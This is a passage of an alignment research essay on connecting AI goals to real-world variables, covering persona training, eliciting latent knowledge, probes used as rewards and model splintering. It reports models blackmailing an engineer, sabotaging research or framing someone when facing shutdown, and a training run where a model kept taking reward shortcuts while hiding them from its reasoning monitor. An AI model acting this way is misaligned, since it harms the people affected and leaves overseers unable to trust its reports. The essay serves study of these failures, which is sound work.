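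When the user in the training examples explicitly asks for insecure code, the model doesn't become broadly misaligned, even though the code is the same. This is the best evidence that the examples affect the model through what they imply. In the calculation above, both characters would write the same program if asked for it, so the odds stay at 99 to 1. A simpler theory, in which a network gets worse in proportion to the number of bad outputs it produces, would not predict this result.

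Studies of networks' internal activity support the same conclusion. Researchers found that a pattern of activity in misaligned versions of GPT-4o also occurred when the network read quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening the pattern produced more misaligned behaviour, and suppressing it produced less. Other researchers found a direction in several models' activity that separates the Assistant from other characters, and the same direction existed before the models were trained as assistants. Marks and colleagues warn that patterns left over from the first phase of training may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case this evidence would make their model look better supported than it is.

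Plain statements can change the character too. One team trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement "An AI called Pangolin answers in German." When they told the model that it was Pangolin, it answered in German, though it had never seen a demonstration. So a designer can shape a model's behaviour by describing a trait in ordinary words, at least for a trait as simple as this.

Selecting a character by a few of its traits is attractive for the pointers problem because nobody has to list every value a decent person has if a few examples of decency bring the others along. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with large-scale future suffering, defines personas in *A Case for Model Persona Research* as collections of correlated tendencies, and hopes to use them where direct supervision is unreliable. But the correlations come from human writing and nobody chose them,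 so the designer also gets the character's other traits, wanted or not. The group notes that training on unpopular aesthetic preferences has also made models malicious.

### Who is behind the character?

If the Assistant's traits explain everything an AI assistant does, making the system safe means giving the Assistant good intentions. Marks and colleagues are unsure that they do, and set out several accounts of where the system's goal-directed behaviour comes from:

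| Account | Source of goal-directed behaviour | Is it enough to understand the Assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Only the simulated characters; the network just runs them | Yes |
| Router | The characters, plus a simple mechanism that chooses between them | Not always |
| Actor | Another human-like character who plays the Assistant | Only if the actor never departs from the role |
| Narrative | A story with the Assistant in it, which may take a bad turn | No |
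| Shoggoth (a tentacled monster from horror fiction) | The network itself, which wears the Assistant as a mask | No |

The router account shows how a system could deceive people even though none of its characters lies. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to be well informed but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate a dishonest Alice, or to simulate Alice most of the time and switch to Bob when the Olympics come up. In the second case, Bob sincerely doesn't know, so someone who examined each character for dishonesty would find none.

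An experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 counts against the purest version of the operating system account. The researchers gave it an unfinished message in which a user assigns one task if a coin lands heads and another if it lands tails, then flips the coin. In one version, heads meant a probability puzzle and tails meant planning to poison a city's water supply. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions, it favoured the result that led to the task it preferred, while the network it was built from gave each result a probability of around one half. The Assistant's preferences were affecting text that was supposed to be the user's. Either the network has acquired those preferences itself, or the Assistant's traits have spread to everything the network simulates, or the network has learned to tell stories in which events turn out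 as the Assistant would prefer.

Trained models show few signs of having goals of their own outside conversations, which is evidence against the "shoggoth" view that an agent with its own goals lies behind the assistant persona. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats outside the usual dialogue format, it continued the text as if the request were part of a computer file.

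More training by trial and error might change this. Networks learned chess and Go from scratch without any human characters to draw on, so goal-directed behaviour can arise without them. A commenter on *A Case for Model Persona Research* argues that current models are already no longer pure simulators, because they have had long practice at tasks where they see the results of their own actions. Marks and colleagues didn't notice their model's predictions getting worse during 2025, when such training increased greatly, but they expect that they might in future.

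### Training that carries over

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested which kinds of training shape a model's character broadly. They started from the earlier finding that several companies' models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios where an AI learns that its operators are about to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average across three tests of this type, which gave it chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

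The obvious remedy was to train the model on similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well. About 10,000 of these examples reduced the rate only to 15%. The researchers then generated new responses with extra instructions that led the AI to discuss its values and the ethics of the situation, and removed the instructions before training. The AI acted just as well in the new examples as in the old ones, but it also gave reasons, and the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much data, it fell to about 1%.

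Training on another set of examples worked equally well with one twenty-eighth as much data. In these examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. The AI had no tools, no goal of its own and nothing at stake, so the examples looked very little like the tests. The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. As the last step in preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values Claude should have. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader set of automated checks, whereas training on the test-like scenarios improved behaviour elsewhere only a little.

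Kutasov and colleagues also tried training without demonstrations of the Assistant, using documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, none of them aimed at the test scenarios. In one experiment, this cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In a separate comparison, the benefit of the constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

These results fit the persona selection model well. Good advice with good reasons is stronger evidence about what sort of character is speaking than a refusal to blackmail somebody, which fits many characters, including one who expects to get caught. The results also show that designers can influence an AI's conduct through concepts stated in ordinary language. But the experiments used small and mid-sized Claude models and a limited set of tests, and Kutasov and colleagues don't expect the methods to stop a model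 from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

Two smaller findings show how the third part of the pointers problem can remain after the first two are solved. In the research sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. After training on the constitution, models also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, and this gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. The network had learned Claude's values and could report them, but hadn't fully attached them to the character it was playing.

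### What are a persona's values about?

Suppose the selected character cares whether Ana's father is lonely. Its concern could be about the father himself, its own beliefs about him, or what would look caring to a reader. All three would usually lead it to say the same caring things.

Human writing favours the first. People in stories who love someone generally want that person to be well, and readers would find it odd if a character were content merely to believe it. A network that simulates Ana faithfully should therefore simulate someone who cares about her father himself. But the network simulates her within a text, where the author decides what is true, so if a story says her father cheered up, he did. The coin experiment shows how this could matter. Writing "heads" in a story makes the coin land heads, but if a user had flipped a real coin, the same tendency to write the outcome the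 model prefers would be wishful thinking and would not affect how the coin landed.

The character can also believe in things that don't exist. Marks and colleagues describe a Claude model that, while running a vending machine business, promised to deliver products in person and said it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Like the wish to make ghosts happy, a promise to bring Ana's father his shopping would refer to something that doesn't exist, in this case a body that is only part of the character's picture of itself. A real situation can also look like fiction. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude treated the blackmail scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and did what AIs do in such stories. If it treated a real office the same way, it would act to suit the plot, and its actions would affect real people.

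Later training pushes a model towards approval, because developers reward replies that people, or models trained to imitate their ratings, judge to be good. Those judgements can be wrong. When Kutasov and colleagues used such a rating model to select examples of good behaviour, the results were even worse than with their first method. Practice with tools pushes the model towards the actual state of the world. A program runs or crashes whatever its author believes and however convincing the explanation, but there is no comparable signal when the father puts down the phone.

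One could try to tell the three motives apart by letting the assistant either ask a neighbour how the father really is, which may bring bad news, or send Ana a warm, reassuring message. An assistant that cares about the father has a reason to ask, one that cares about its own beliefs has a reason not to, and one that cares about approval will do whatever it expects Ana to like. The blackmail tests can't separate these motives because all three give a reason to avoid blackmail, which harms its victim, conflicts with a decent character's beliefs about itself and appals almost any reader.

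## Can a goal be attached to a variable inside a trained network?

An assistant that aims to help Ana's father and one that aims only to seem kind may behave identically in every case their trainers can check. If researchers could find the network's variable for the father's loneliness, they could base the system's reward on that variable, or make it the target of the system's plans, instead of relying on how he sounds on the phone. The pointers problem then returns almost in Wentworth's original form, because people have to identify a variable in a model they didn't design.

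### The diamond vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gave this task its standard form. It describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A network called the predictor uses the video so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will record next. People judge how good some of these predicted videos look, and a second network learns to imitate their judgements. A search procedure then picks the actions whose predicted video the second network rates highest.

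Many of the action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, and another might tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after the real one is gone. People would approve of both videos. Extra cameras would help until the search found plans that fooled them all. Christiano and colleagues think it is unnecessarily dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that is supposed to guard it.

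The predictor, however, must have taken the tampering into account, or it couldn't have predicted what the camera would show once the camera stopped showing the room. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report facts like this one, which its predictions depend on but don't reveal.

The ELK problem needs a predictor but no utility function. The predictor has no preference about the diamond, and the only goal comes from the human judgements and the search. The problem would therefore remain even if trained networks had no values. Christiano and colleagues also argue that a solution could supply a goal, because honest answers to quite narrow questions, such as whether the diamond is still there, may be enough to define an acceptable utility function for a very powerful AI.

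### Two reporters with the same score

The obvious approach is to add a reporter, a network that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions in ordinary language. People can train it on cases where they are sure of the answer, such as plans by a weak AI whose attempts at tampering are easy to spot. They hope it will answer as honestly about plans they can't follow.

To show how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human both make inferences with networks of variables, much like Wentworth's causal graph. The human's network has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The predictor's network might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. One possible reporter, the direct translator, finds the diamond among these variables, converts its position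 into the human's terms and answers accordingly. Another, the human simulator, uses only the actions and the video to predict what a person who saw them would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the vault | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
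| A thief takes it and tapes a crude drawing over the lens | The drawing | No | No |
| A thief takes it and feeds the camera a perfect fake image | The diamond | No | Yes |

People can label the first three cases correctly, so only those go into the training data. Both reporters get all three right and have identical training loss. They disagree only in the last case, which is the one the reporter was built for. If the labellers make a mistake, the human simulator reproduces it and scores better than the direct translator. Wentworth made the same objection to Turner's plan for training a robot with diamonds, but here the difficulty remains even if the labels are perfect.

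If two reporters fit the data equally well, a strong preference for the simpler one could select the wrong reporter for the systems that people understand least. The direct translator has to convert from the predictor's whole model, and that conversion may become more complicated as the model grows larger and stranger. The human simulator only has to model people, who don't become more complicated when the predictor does.

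The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal, submitted in response to a public call for ideas, to reward reporters whose answers vary more. The human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video looks the same, while the direct translator's answers also depend on what really happened. The counterexample is a reporter that varies its answers at random.

Christiano and colleagues look for counterexamples like this one, which only have to be possible. They find it plausible that ordinary training would produce the direct translator, because the predictor already represents what is going on and translating that may be the most natural way to answer. Their argument shows that good answers in training can't guarantee honest ones later, but how often real networks go wrong is an empirical question.

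Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes a follow-up approach meant to avoid translation, so nobody would have to find the variable for the diamond. Researchers would look for an explanation of why the predictor normally predicts a picture of the diamond, then flag any plan for which it predicts the same picture for a different reason. But a harmless change, such as a new type of lock, could also alter the reason, so people would still need a way to tell which differences matter.

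### Would a solution prove too much?

A response to ARC's work argues that even a modest solution to ELK would be implausibly powerful. It defines an automated ontology identifier as a method that takes a predictor and people's answers for some easy cases, and returns a reporter. The reporter must never answer "yes" when the truth is "no", although it may wrongly answer "no", and it must answer "yes" in at least one case outside the easy ones.

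Since every "yes" is reliable, people could add the new case to the easy ones, train another predictor on a different prediction task and run the method again. If they can always find a predictor whose calculations contain the information needed for the next step, the process will stop only when it has covered every case. The result would be an oracle that could apply the concept of a diamond in any circumstances, however strange, even though people had given it only ordinary examples.

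The researchers who made this argument doubt that such an oracle could exist, because extending a concept to a new case involves a value judgement. Suppose a robot surgeon turns a pet dog into its exact mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog seems healthy but soon starves, because its body can't use any food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond, however, is as good as the original. Whether mirroring matters depends on what people want from dogs and diamonds. The training answers covered only plain matters of fact, so it is unclear where the oracle would have got its information about values.

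They offer this as a puzzle, not as a proof that ELK is impossible. They also haven't shown that the process would ever reach the end. If the first round covered another 10% of all cases, and each later round added half as many as the one before, the total gain would never exceed 20%.

One commenter replied that a reporter doesn't need an answer for every case. If somebody takes the diamond apart molecule by molecule and reassembles it, the reporter could output "ambiguous", and a planner that requires a clear "yes" would choose another plan. Another commenter thought the argument changes its subject halfway through. It begins with cases where the question has an objective answer, but the supposedly absurd result is that a reporter could handle cases where the question has no clear meaning. If those cases were included from the start, there would be no reason to believe a suitable predictor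 always exists.

The researchers answered that a reporter needs information about people's values even to detect that a case is ambiguous. Someone who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would call the dog healthy and would find nothing wrong even in an autopsy. This point holds for the dog, but the replies seem strong enough for the vault, where theft and camera tampering are clear events that people fail to see. A solution to ELK could report such events without settling what counts as a diamond, or how withdrawn Ana's father would have to be to count as lonely.

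### Retargeting the search

A reporter only answers questions, so something else has to connect the variable it reads to what the system does. In 2022, Wentworth proposed making that connection inside the network.

The proposal assumes that a capable network will contain a general-purpose search process, which accepts a target and returns a plan for reaching it. One reason to expect this is that plans have subgoals. A system that sets out to cook dinner may have to find a recipe, then a shop, then the car keys. A single search process that accepts any of these targets uses fewer resources than a separate process for each. The proposal also assumes that the network has a concept close enough to what people want, which is more likely if people's concepts are natural latents.

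Researchers would then have to find the concept and the place where the search process reads its target, and write the concept into that place. The concept might be human values as a whole or something more modest, such as what the user intends. Researchers would not have to define it in words or understand most of the network.

In effect, Wentworth assumes that training has rebuilt much of the explicit agent, with a world model, a search process and a separate place for the goal. He also needs the concept to be in a form the search process can use, and the search process to control what the system does. If the system also acts on habits that bypass the search, those habits will continue after the edit.

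The game-playing networks partly support this idea, since researchers redirected both the maze agent and the Sokoban agent by editing their internal activity. But the maze edit changed a location, not a concept, and nobody has found a place in the Sokoban network to write a different kind of goal, such as keeping the boxes apart.

Choosing the wrong variable would be worse than choosing none. Suppose researchers looked for the variable for "the diamond is safe" and instead found the one for "a person would conclude that the diamond is safe". The two would match in every example they had checked, but a search process aimed at the second could succeed by producing convincing fakes. Retargeting the search therefore doesn't replace ELK, because researchers who misidentified the variable would give the system the wrong goal.

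### Reading what a language model believes

Researchers can now test parts of ELK on language models, using facts people can look up. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) studied false factual claims by Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google. They asked it thousands of questions that call for long, detailed answers and had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, check the claims with a web search. They then trained probes to predict Gemini's verdicts from Gemma's internal activity.

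Given one false claim and one true claim, the main probe rated the false one as more doubtful 94% of the time. It did worse on answers as Gemma wrote them, after the training described below. About 85% of the claims it flagged were false, but it flagged only 56% of the false claims.

Another comparison is closer to ELK. The researchers had Gemma generate up to 256 corrections for each of its errors, then chose among them in two ways. One used probes trained to recognise good corrections, and the other prompted Gemma to score its own corrections from 1 to 10. With 256 corrections to choose from, the probes' choices were right nearly 15 percentage points more often. Gemma's activity therefore contained a better ranking of the corrections than its scores did.

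*Features as Rewards*, a shorter account from Goodfire, the interpretability company where Prasad and colleagues work, suggests three reasons a model might not use information it contains. It may have no clear signal of whether the task calls for facts or invention, since people also ask it for fiction. Its earlier training may have rewarded fluent, confident answers. Or the part of the network that checks a fact may have little influence on the part that writes the claim.

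These probes are reporters in ARC's sense, so the question about the two reporters applies to them. They learned from Gemini's verdicts, and Prasad and colleagues evaluated them mainly with the same grading system, backed by manual checks. A probe that detected falsehood and one that detected whatever Gemini would call false would have done almost equally well. The probes are too simple to imitate a web search, which counts in favour of the view that they detect falsehood, but they could still learn which sorts of claim Gemini tends to reject.

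Chance can also produce convincing readings. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had deliberately left out a standard statistical correction. If you test 1,000 unresponsive regions at the usual 5% threshold, about 50 will appear to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) warns that probes and even causal experiments can likewise yield plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random. It recommends testing each finding against a definite alternative. For ELK, an obvious alternative is that the probe predicts what the labeller would say.

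Some newer methods need no labeller. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One copy describes a piece of the original model's internal activity in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activity from the description. The reward depends on how closely the rebuilt activity matches the original, so there is no human verdict to imitate. However, the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful explanations, so a description could help the second copy by working as a private code. The descriptions were still useful before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, when they revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it. The researchers supported these findings with other methods.

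Networks may also be easier to read than researchers feared. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe preliminary results from an improved tool for reading the concepts a model uses partway through its calculations. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further and argues for the working hypothesis that people can understand most individual neurons even in models with trillions of parameters. If it holds, researchers could look for a concept among the network's own neurons without first training another model to untangle them, though they would still be most likely to recognise concepts they already had names for.

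### A variable that moves other variables

A probe can detect a concept accurately and still be a poor tool for changing it. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested this with concepts they could control, including the sentiment, tense and grammatical voice of a text. They used several methods to extract features, which are patterns of internal activity meant to represent single concepts. Each feature typically responded to only one concept, but many features responded to the same concept. Strengthening a single feature often changed several concepts at once, even in idealised conditions.

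A feature that tracks one concept can also affect others, because what activates a feature can differ from what it affects. For example, a feature might become active only for sad sentences but still influence the network's choice of tense. Mueller and colleagues conclude that a clean correlation between a feature and a concept doesn't show that one can change the concept alone. Showing that two features occupy separate parts of the network's activity isn't enough either.

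Retargeting depends on making such a change. Suppose someone found a feature that was active only when a text described a lonely person. They could not assume that giving a system the goal of reducing that feature's activity would affect only loneliness, because the feature might also influence how the system represents old age or living alone. Tests that cover many concepts can reveal some of these side effects, but only for the concepts the testers thought to include.

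### Internal features as rewards

Trainers can use a reading of a variable as a reward and let training adjust the behaviour, instead of editing the variable itself. This was the main purpose of the experiment by Prasad and colleagues. When a probe flagged one of Gemma's claims, Gemma kept, retracted or corrected it. Other probes then scored the response, and reinforcement learning strengthened whatever scored well.

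Training could change the model's internal activity so that the probe gives high scores, without making the model any more truthful. To prevent this, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. The model being trained, called the student, writes a correction, the frozen copy reads it, and the probes examine the copy's activity. Changes to the student's weights can't alter how the copy represents a given text, so the student can raise its score only by writing something different.

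It could still write something that fools the copy, so the researchers multiplied the probe's score by two others, one for readability and one for whether the text had any relevant content. If all three scores run from 0 to 1, a correction that scores 0.8 from the probe, 0.9 for readability and 1 for content earns 0.72. Nonsense that scores 1 from the probe but 0 for readability earns 0. This removes crude tricks, but a fluent, plausible correction that is wrong can still score well.

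The complete system reduced false claims by 58%. Inserting corrections into the answer while Gemma was still writing it accounted for 35 percentage points, because it stopped later sentences from building on an error. The corrections themselves accounted for 13 points, and only 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place. Goodfire reports that an untrained Gemma gained about 25 points from having corrections inserted as it wrote. The 10-point reduction from the trained model matters most to whether training can attach a goal to an internal variable, because it remains when nobody is running the probes.

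The model's answers contained 63.4 checkable claims on average, compared with 63.6 before training, so it didn't achieve this by saying less. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, while Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000.

The trained model's goal is less clear. It may now aim more at making true claims, or it may have learned a habit of caution around names and dates it is unsure of, and the reward would strengthen either. The method also needs labels, which here came from the web. For Ana's father, the labels could come from novels and diaries, but researchers would then rely on the probe to generalise from cases with a known answer to cases without one, as ARC's reporter must.

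### When training reaches the reading

Researchers have shown that optimisation can produce internal activity that hides harmful behaviour from a probe. The risk is greatest when a model's reward depends on a reading of its own internal activity, because training can then change either the behaviour or the way the network represents it. Taking the reading from a frozen copy of the network prevents the second change, but the model's text could still cause a false reading in the copy.

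In Goodfire's experiment, changing the behaviour seems to have been easier than evading the probes. The reward probes worked as well on the trained model's activity as on the frozen copy's, which suggests training hadn't disturbed the representations they read. But the training lasted only 360 steps, and the comparison used only one run. Prasad and colleagues accept that the result might change with more optimisation, and Goodfire calls it "only a first data point".

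Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes the opposite case. It involved written reasoning, the text that many language models produce before they answer. This is the easiest reading of a model's thinking to obtain, since nobody has to train a probe. In one small training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the reasoning as well, where a shortcut means earning the reward without doing the task as intended.

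Mentions of shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell by 61% during training, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%, so anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have wrongly thought it was improving. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46.

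Cheng also quotes a comparison with a similar run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty on the reasoning caused the drop. The run was small and wasn't part of any released model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the case as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

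The two results are compatible because training takes whatever route to the reward is easiest to learn. Leaving out a few words is easier than giving up a shortcut that earns reward. Writing a better correction was apparently easier than finding text that would mislead a frozen copy of Gemma. Trainers can't yet predict which route will be easier in a new case, so they need a second reading that isn't used in the reward. Google's run would have looked like a success without one.

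This gives developers a reason to keep some readings for monitoring only. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the need for such readings is growing. According to the update, Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at fully understanding how networks work, but now prioritizes research that could help with safety within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a similar change at Google DeepMind in December 2025.

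One of Lindsey's reasons is that written reasoning is becoming less useful as evidence. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Investigations of misbehaviour also often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which its words may not reveal.

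Lindsey writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but that translating internal activity into text is proving easier. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Errors in a reading of internal activity also do less harm when the reading is used for monitoring than when it is used as a goal. If a monitor misses half of the false claims, people still learn about the other half, whereas a system that plans to satisfy the same reading has a reason to seek out the cases the reading misses.

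## What happens to learned values when the learned concepts change?

A monitor that reads loneliness from a network's internal activity works only as long as the network keeps representing loneliness in the same way. Learned values also depend on how the network represents concepts. If further training alters an assistant's concept of loneliness, whatever connects that concept to the assistant's actions has to change with it for the value to keep working. Whether it does depends on the network's design and on whether anything keeps correcting the connection.

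### Agents with a separate reward predictor

Some trained agents look a lot like the explicit agent. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) describes MuZero, a game-playing agent with three learned parts. The first turns the agent's observations into a hidden state, a list of numbers. The second predicts how each possible action would change the hidden state and how much reward it would bring. The third estimates the total future reward and suggests good moves. MuZero uses all three to search through sequences of moves before it makes one. Nobody gave it the rules of Go, chess or shogi, but it matched AlphaZero, an earlier program that had them.

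MuZero's hidden state resembles a world model, and its predicted reward resembles a utility function defined over that model. The researchers trained the parts together, and only to predict rewards, future scores and good moves, so the hidden state doesn't have to match the true state of the game or even contain enough information to reconstruct the board. MuZero's rewards helped to shape its ontology, whereas De Blanc's programmers chose an ontology first and then wrote a utility function for it.

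Dreamer, another series of agents, learns its concepts mainly by predicting what it will see. An experiment in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) showed that the second version needed images but not rewards to learn a useful representation. On some games, concepts learned purely from images worked better than concepts shaped by reward. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes the third version, which also learns to compress and reconstruct its inputs, and predicts rewards.

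According to *Learning Representations for Pixel-based Control* (2021), concepts learned from reward alone can collapse if the agent receives no reward for a long time, because nothing then forces the network to represent different situations differently. An agent could lose its concept of the thing it was supposed to seek because that thing is rare.

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, built a fourth version of Dreamer, which finds diamonds in the video game Minecraft. Its world model first learned from recordings of the game. The researchers then added a reward predictor, and the agent practised in games that the world model simulated, with the predictor supplying the rewards. The reward predictor reads the world model, but the world model receives no information about the current task, so the task doesn't directly influence the model's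 predictions. The researchers didn't have to find the variable for diamonds, because the reward predictor learned what to detect from the rewards in the recordings.

### When the reward weights stop learning

A small example shows what can go wrong between the two parts. Suppose an agent's encoder, the part that turns observations into internal numbers, describes each state with two numbers, z₁ and z₂. The reward predictor multiplies them by weights and adds the results:

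r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂

The weights are (1, 0). The encoder gives (1, 0) for the state the designers want, which scores 1, and (0, 1) for a state they don't want, which scores 0. Further training then makes the encoder swap the two numbers. The new code contains the same information, and the agent can predict its surroundings as well as before. But if the weights are frozen, the wanted state now scores 0 and the unwanted one scores 1, so the agent will plan competently for the unwanted state.

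If the system keeps receiving rewards, the weights can recover. A standard learning rule changes each weight by the learning rate times the error times the input. With a learning rate of 0.5, one example of the wanted state raises w₂ from 0 to 0.5, and one example of the unwanted state lowers w₁ from 1 to 0.5. Each further pair of examples halves the remaining error, so after ten pairs the weights are about (0.001, 0.999) and the scores are right again. If the encoder also learns from these rewards, part of the correction can occur in the encoder instead of the weights.

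The new weights serve the same purpose as de Blanc's φ, because using them amounts to translating the new code back into the old one and applying the old weights. De Blanc searched for φ by comparing the structure of two models, but here training finds it from labelled examples. Engineers who had saved the old encoder could do without the labels by running both encoders on the same observations and matching each new code to the old one. This would recover what the old code could express, but it would not supply values for new distinctions, such as the one between carbon-14 and ordinary carbon.

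Roboticists have run into the frozen-weights problem in practice. In *Simulation Distillation*, Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) trained world models in a simulator and moved them to real robots. A robot arm had to insert a peg in a hole or screw a leg into a table, and a four-legged robot had to cross a slippery slope or a foam mattress. On the real robots, the researchers trained only the part of the model that predicts how actions change its internal state. They froze the encoder, the reward predictor and the value function, which estimates future reward.

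This worked well with only 15 to 30 minutes of real experience. On the slope, the average prediction error fell from 0.076 to 0.019, and the robot began to plan for its feet slipping. But when the researchers also trained the encoder, they saw "complete performance loss". The frozen reward and value predictors were receiving codes unlike any they were trained on.

Retraining the reward predictor would have required accurate rewards, which are easy to get in a simulator that tracks the exact position of the peg. A real robot has to estimate that position from its cameras and other sensors. Retraining can reconnect a reward predictor to a changed concept only when someone still knows the correct rewards.

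Freezing the encoder solves the problem by fixing the ontology. The robot can learn new facts about how the world behaves, but only in terms it already has, like Arbital's diamond maximiser with its classical atoms. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that frozen reward and value predictors can limit performance once they no longer distinguish good real-world behaviour from better behaviour. Hafner and colleagues also freeze the main network of Dreamer 4 while the agent practises. They note that training the whole network gives slightly better results, but would require them to keep training the reward predictor and the other parts on their original tasks to preserve what those parts do.

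### Readings that go out of date

Most language models have no separate reward predictor that someone could freeze. Training changes their concepts together with whatever uses those concepts. A probe, or any other tool that reads the network from outside, stays the same unless someone retrains it.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) tested one such reading. A language model's tendency to refuse harmful requests depends partly on a single direction in its internal activity, so researchers can change how often it refuses by strengthening or weakening that direction. The direction exists before developers train the model as an assistant, but that training changes it, and the original direction has only a limited effect on the finished model. Earlier work had found that the finished model's direction does work when applied to the original model.

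The behaviour persisted. Developers train assistants partly to refuse harmful requests, so training could adjust the rest of the network to the new direction. A monitor or steering tool built on the old direction would have become outdated.

Other readings have lasted longer. Goodfire's probes for false claims still worked after 360 steps of training, and the direction that separates the Assistant from other characters was present before assistant training began. There is no general rule yet for which readings survive training, so anyone who relies on a reading has to check it after each round.

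If a value has many parts, some can survive a change while others don't. tsvibt (2025), in *Ah Motiva 2*, argues that a human value is not a single piece of brain, concept or plan. Seeing a friend you have drifted away from may bring a moment of warmth that fades without drawing you back into your old ways of being together. Someone relying on a probe for warmth would conclude that the friendship was intact. tsvibt leaves open whether a more cleanly designed mind would keep its values separate from the rest of its thinking.

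### Features that come apart

Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, has proposed a more general way to describe how a new model affects a value. He describes a model by its features, the situations it applies to and the probabilities it assigns to some features given others. Under a better model, a value defined on the old features may have several interpretations. If the most natural ones conflict in situations that can arise, the value has splintered. Armstrong calls the general problem model splintering.

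One of his examples, adapted from Yudkowsky, is a machine that sorts red cubes from blue eggs. The cubes are also smooth and dark, whereas the eggs are furry and glow. The machine earns a point for each red object it finds, and at first it registers only colour. When its model improves to include the other features, the reward could be any mixture of the form

R = a·red + b·smooth + c·cube + d·dark, with a + b + c + d = 1

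where each feature counts as 1 if the object has it and 0 if it doesn't. As with diamonds and glitter in Turner's training, every such mixture fits all the old objects, so the better model alone has done no harm. Then a furry red cube arrives. A reward for colour alone gives it 1, a reward for smoothness alone gives it 0, and an equal mixture gives it 0.75.

Armstrong proposes looking for such disagreements and treating them as a signal to act cautiously or ask a person. The machine would need only a way to handle the odd objects it meets, not a definition of a red cube that covers every possible universe. This is more modest than de Blanc's translation and seems more achievable. But asking people works only if they know the answer. "Honour" once seemed to be a single thing and has since broken up into several more specific ideas, so people may not know what a machine that valued honour should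 do now.

One commenter objected that this approach mixes failures caused by changes in a program's features with failures caused by changes in its surroundings. A program trained only on black cats and white dogs may learn to tell them apart by colour, and it will then misclassify the first white cat it sees, even though its features haven't changed. Armstrong replied that the same remedies might work for both kinds of failure. The commenter agreed, but thought that preventing them would require different methods, and doubted that any measure of uncertainty would catch every dangerous case.

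Armstrong's test is harder to apply to a trained network than to the sorting machine. Nobody has a list of the network's features, and the network doesn't hold several candidate rewards to compare. Training has already fixed some equivalent of a, b, c and d, so a furry red cube gets a definite score, and the network may contain no sign that the score could have been different.

### Values that grow simpler

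Values can also merge. *Value systematization*, an essay by Richard Ngo, describes how an agent may come to treat its earlier values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. Scientists did something similar with beliefs when they came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. Ngo's clearest human example is utilitarians, who start from much the same moral intuitions as other people and end up caring mainly about total welfare.

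Ngo thinks two pressures determine how far this goes: a preference for simple values, and conservatism, which is the tendency to preserve existing values and goals. Neural networks have both, because training favours simple solutions that generalise but changes the weights in small steps, so what a network already represents tends to change slowly.

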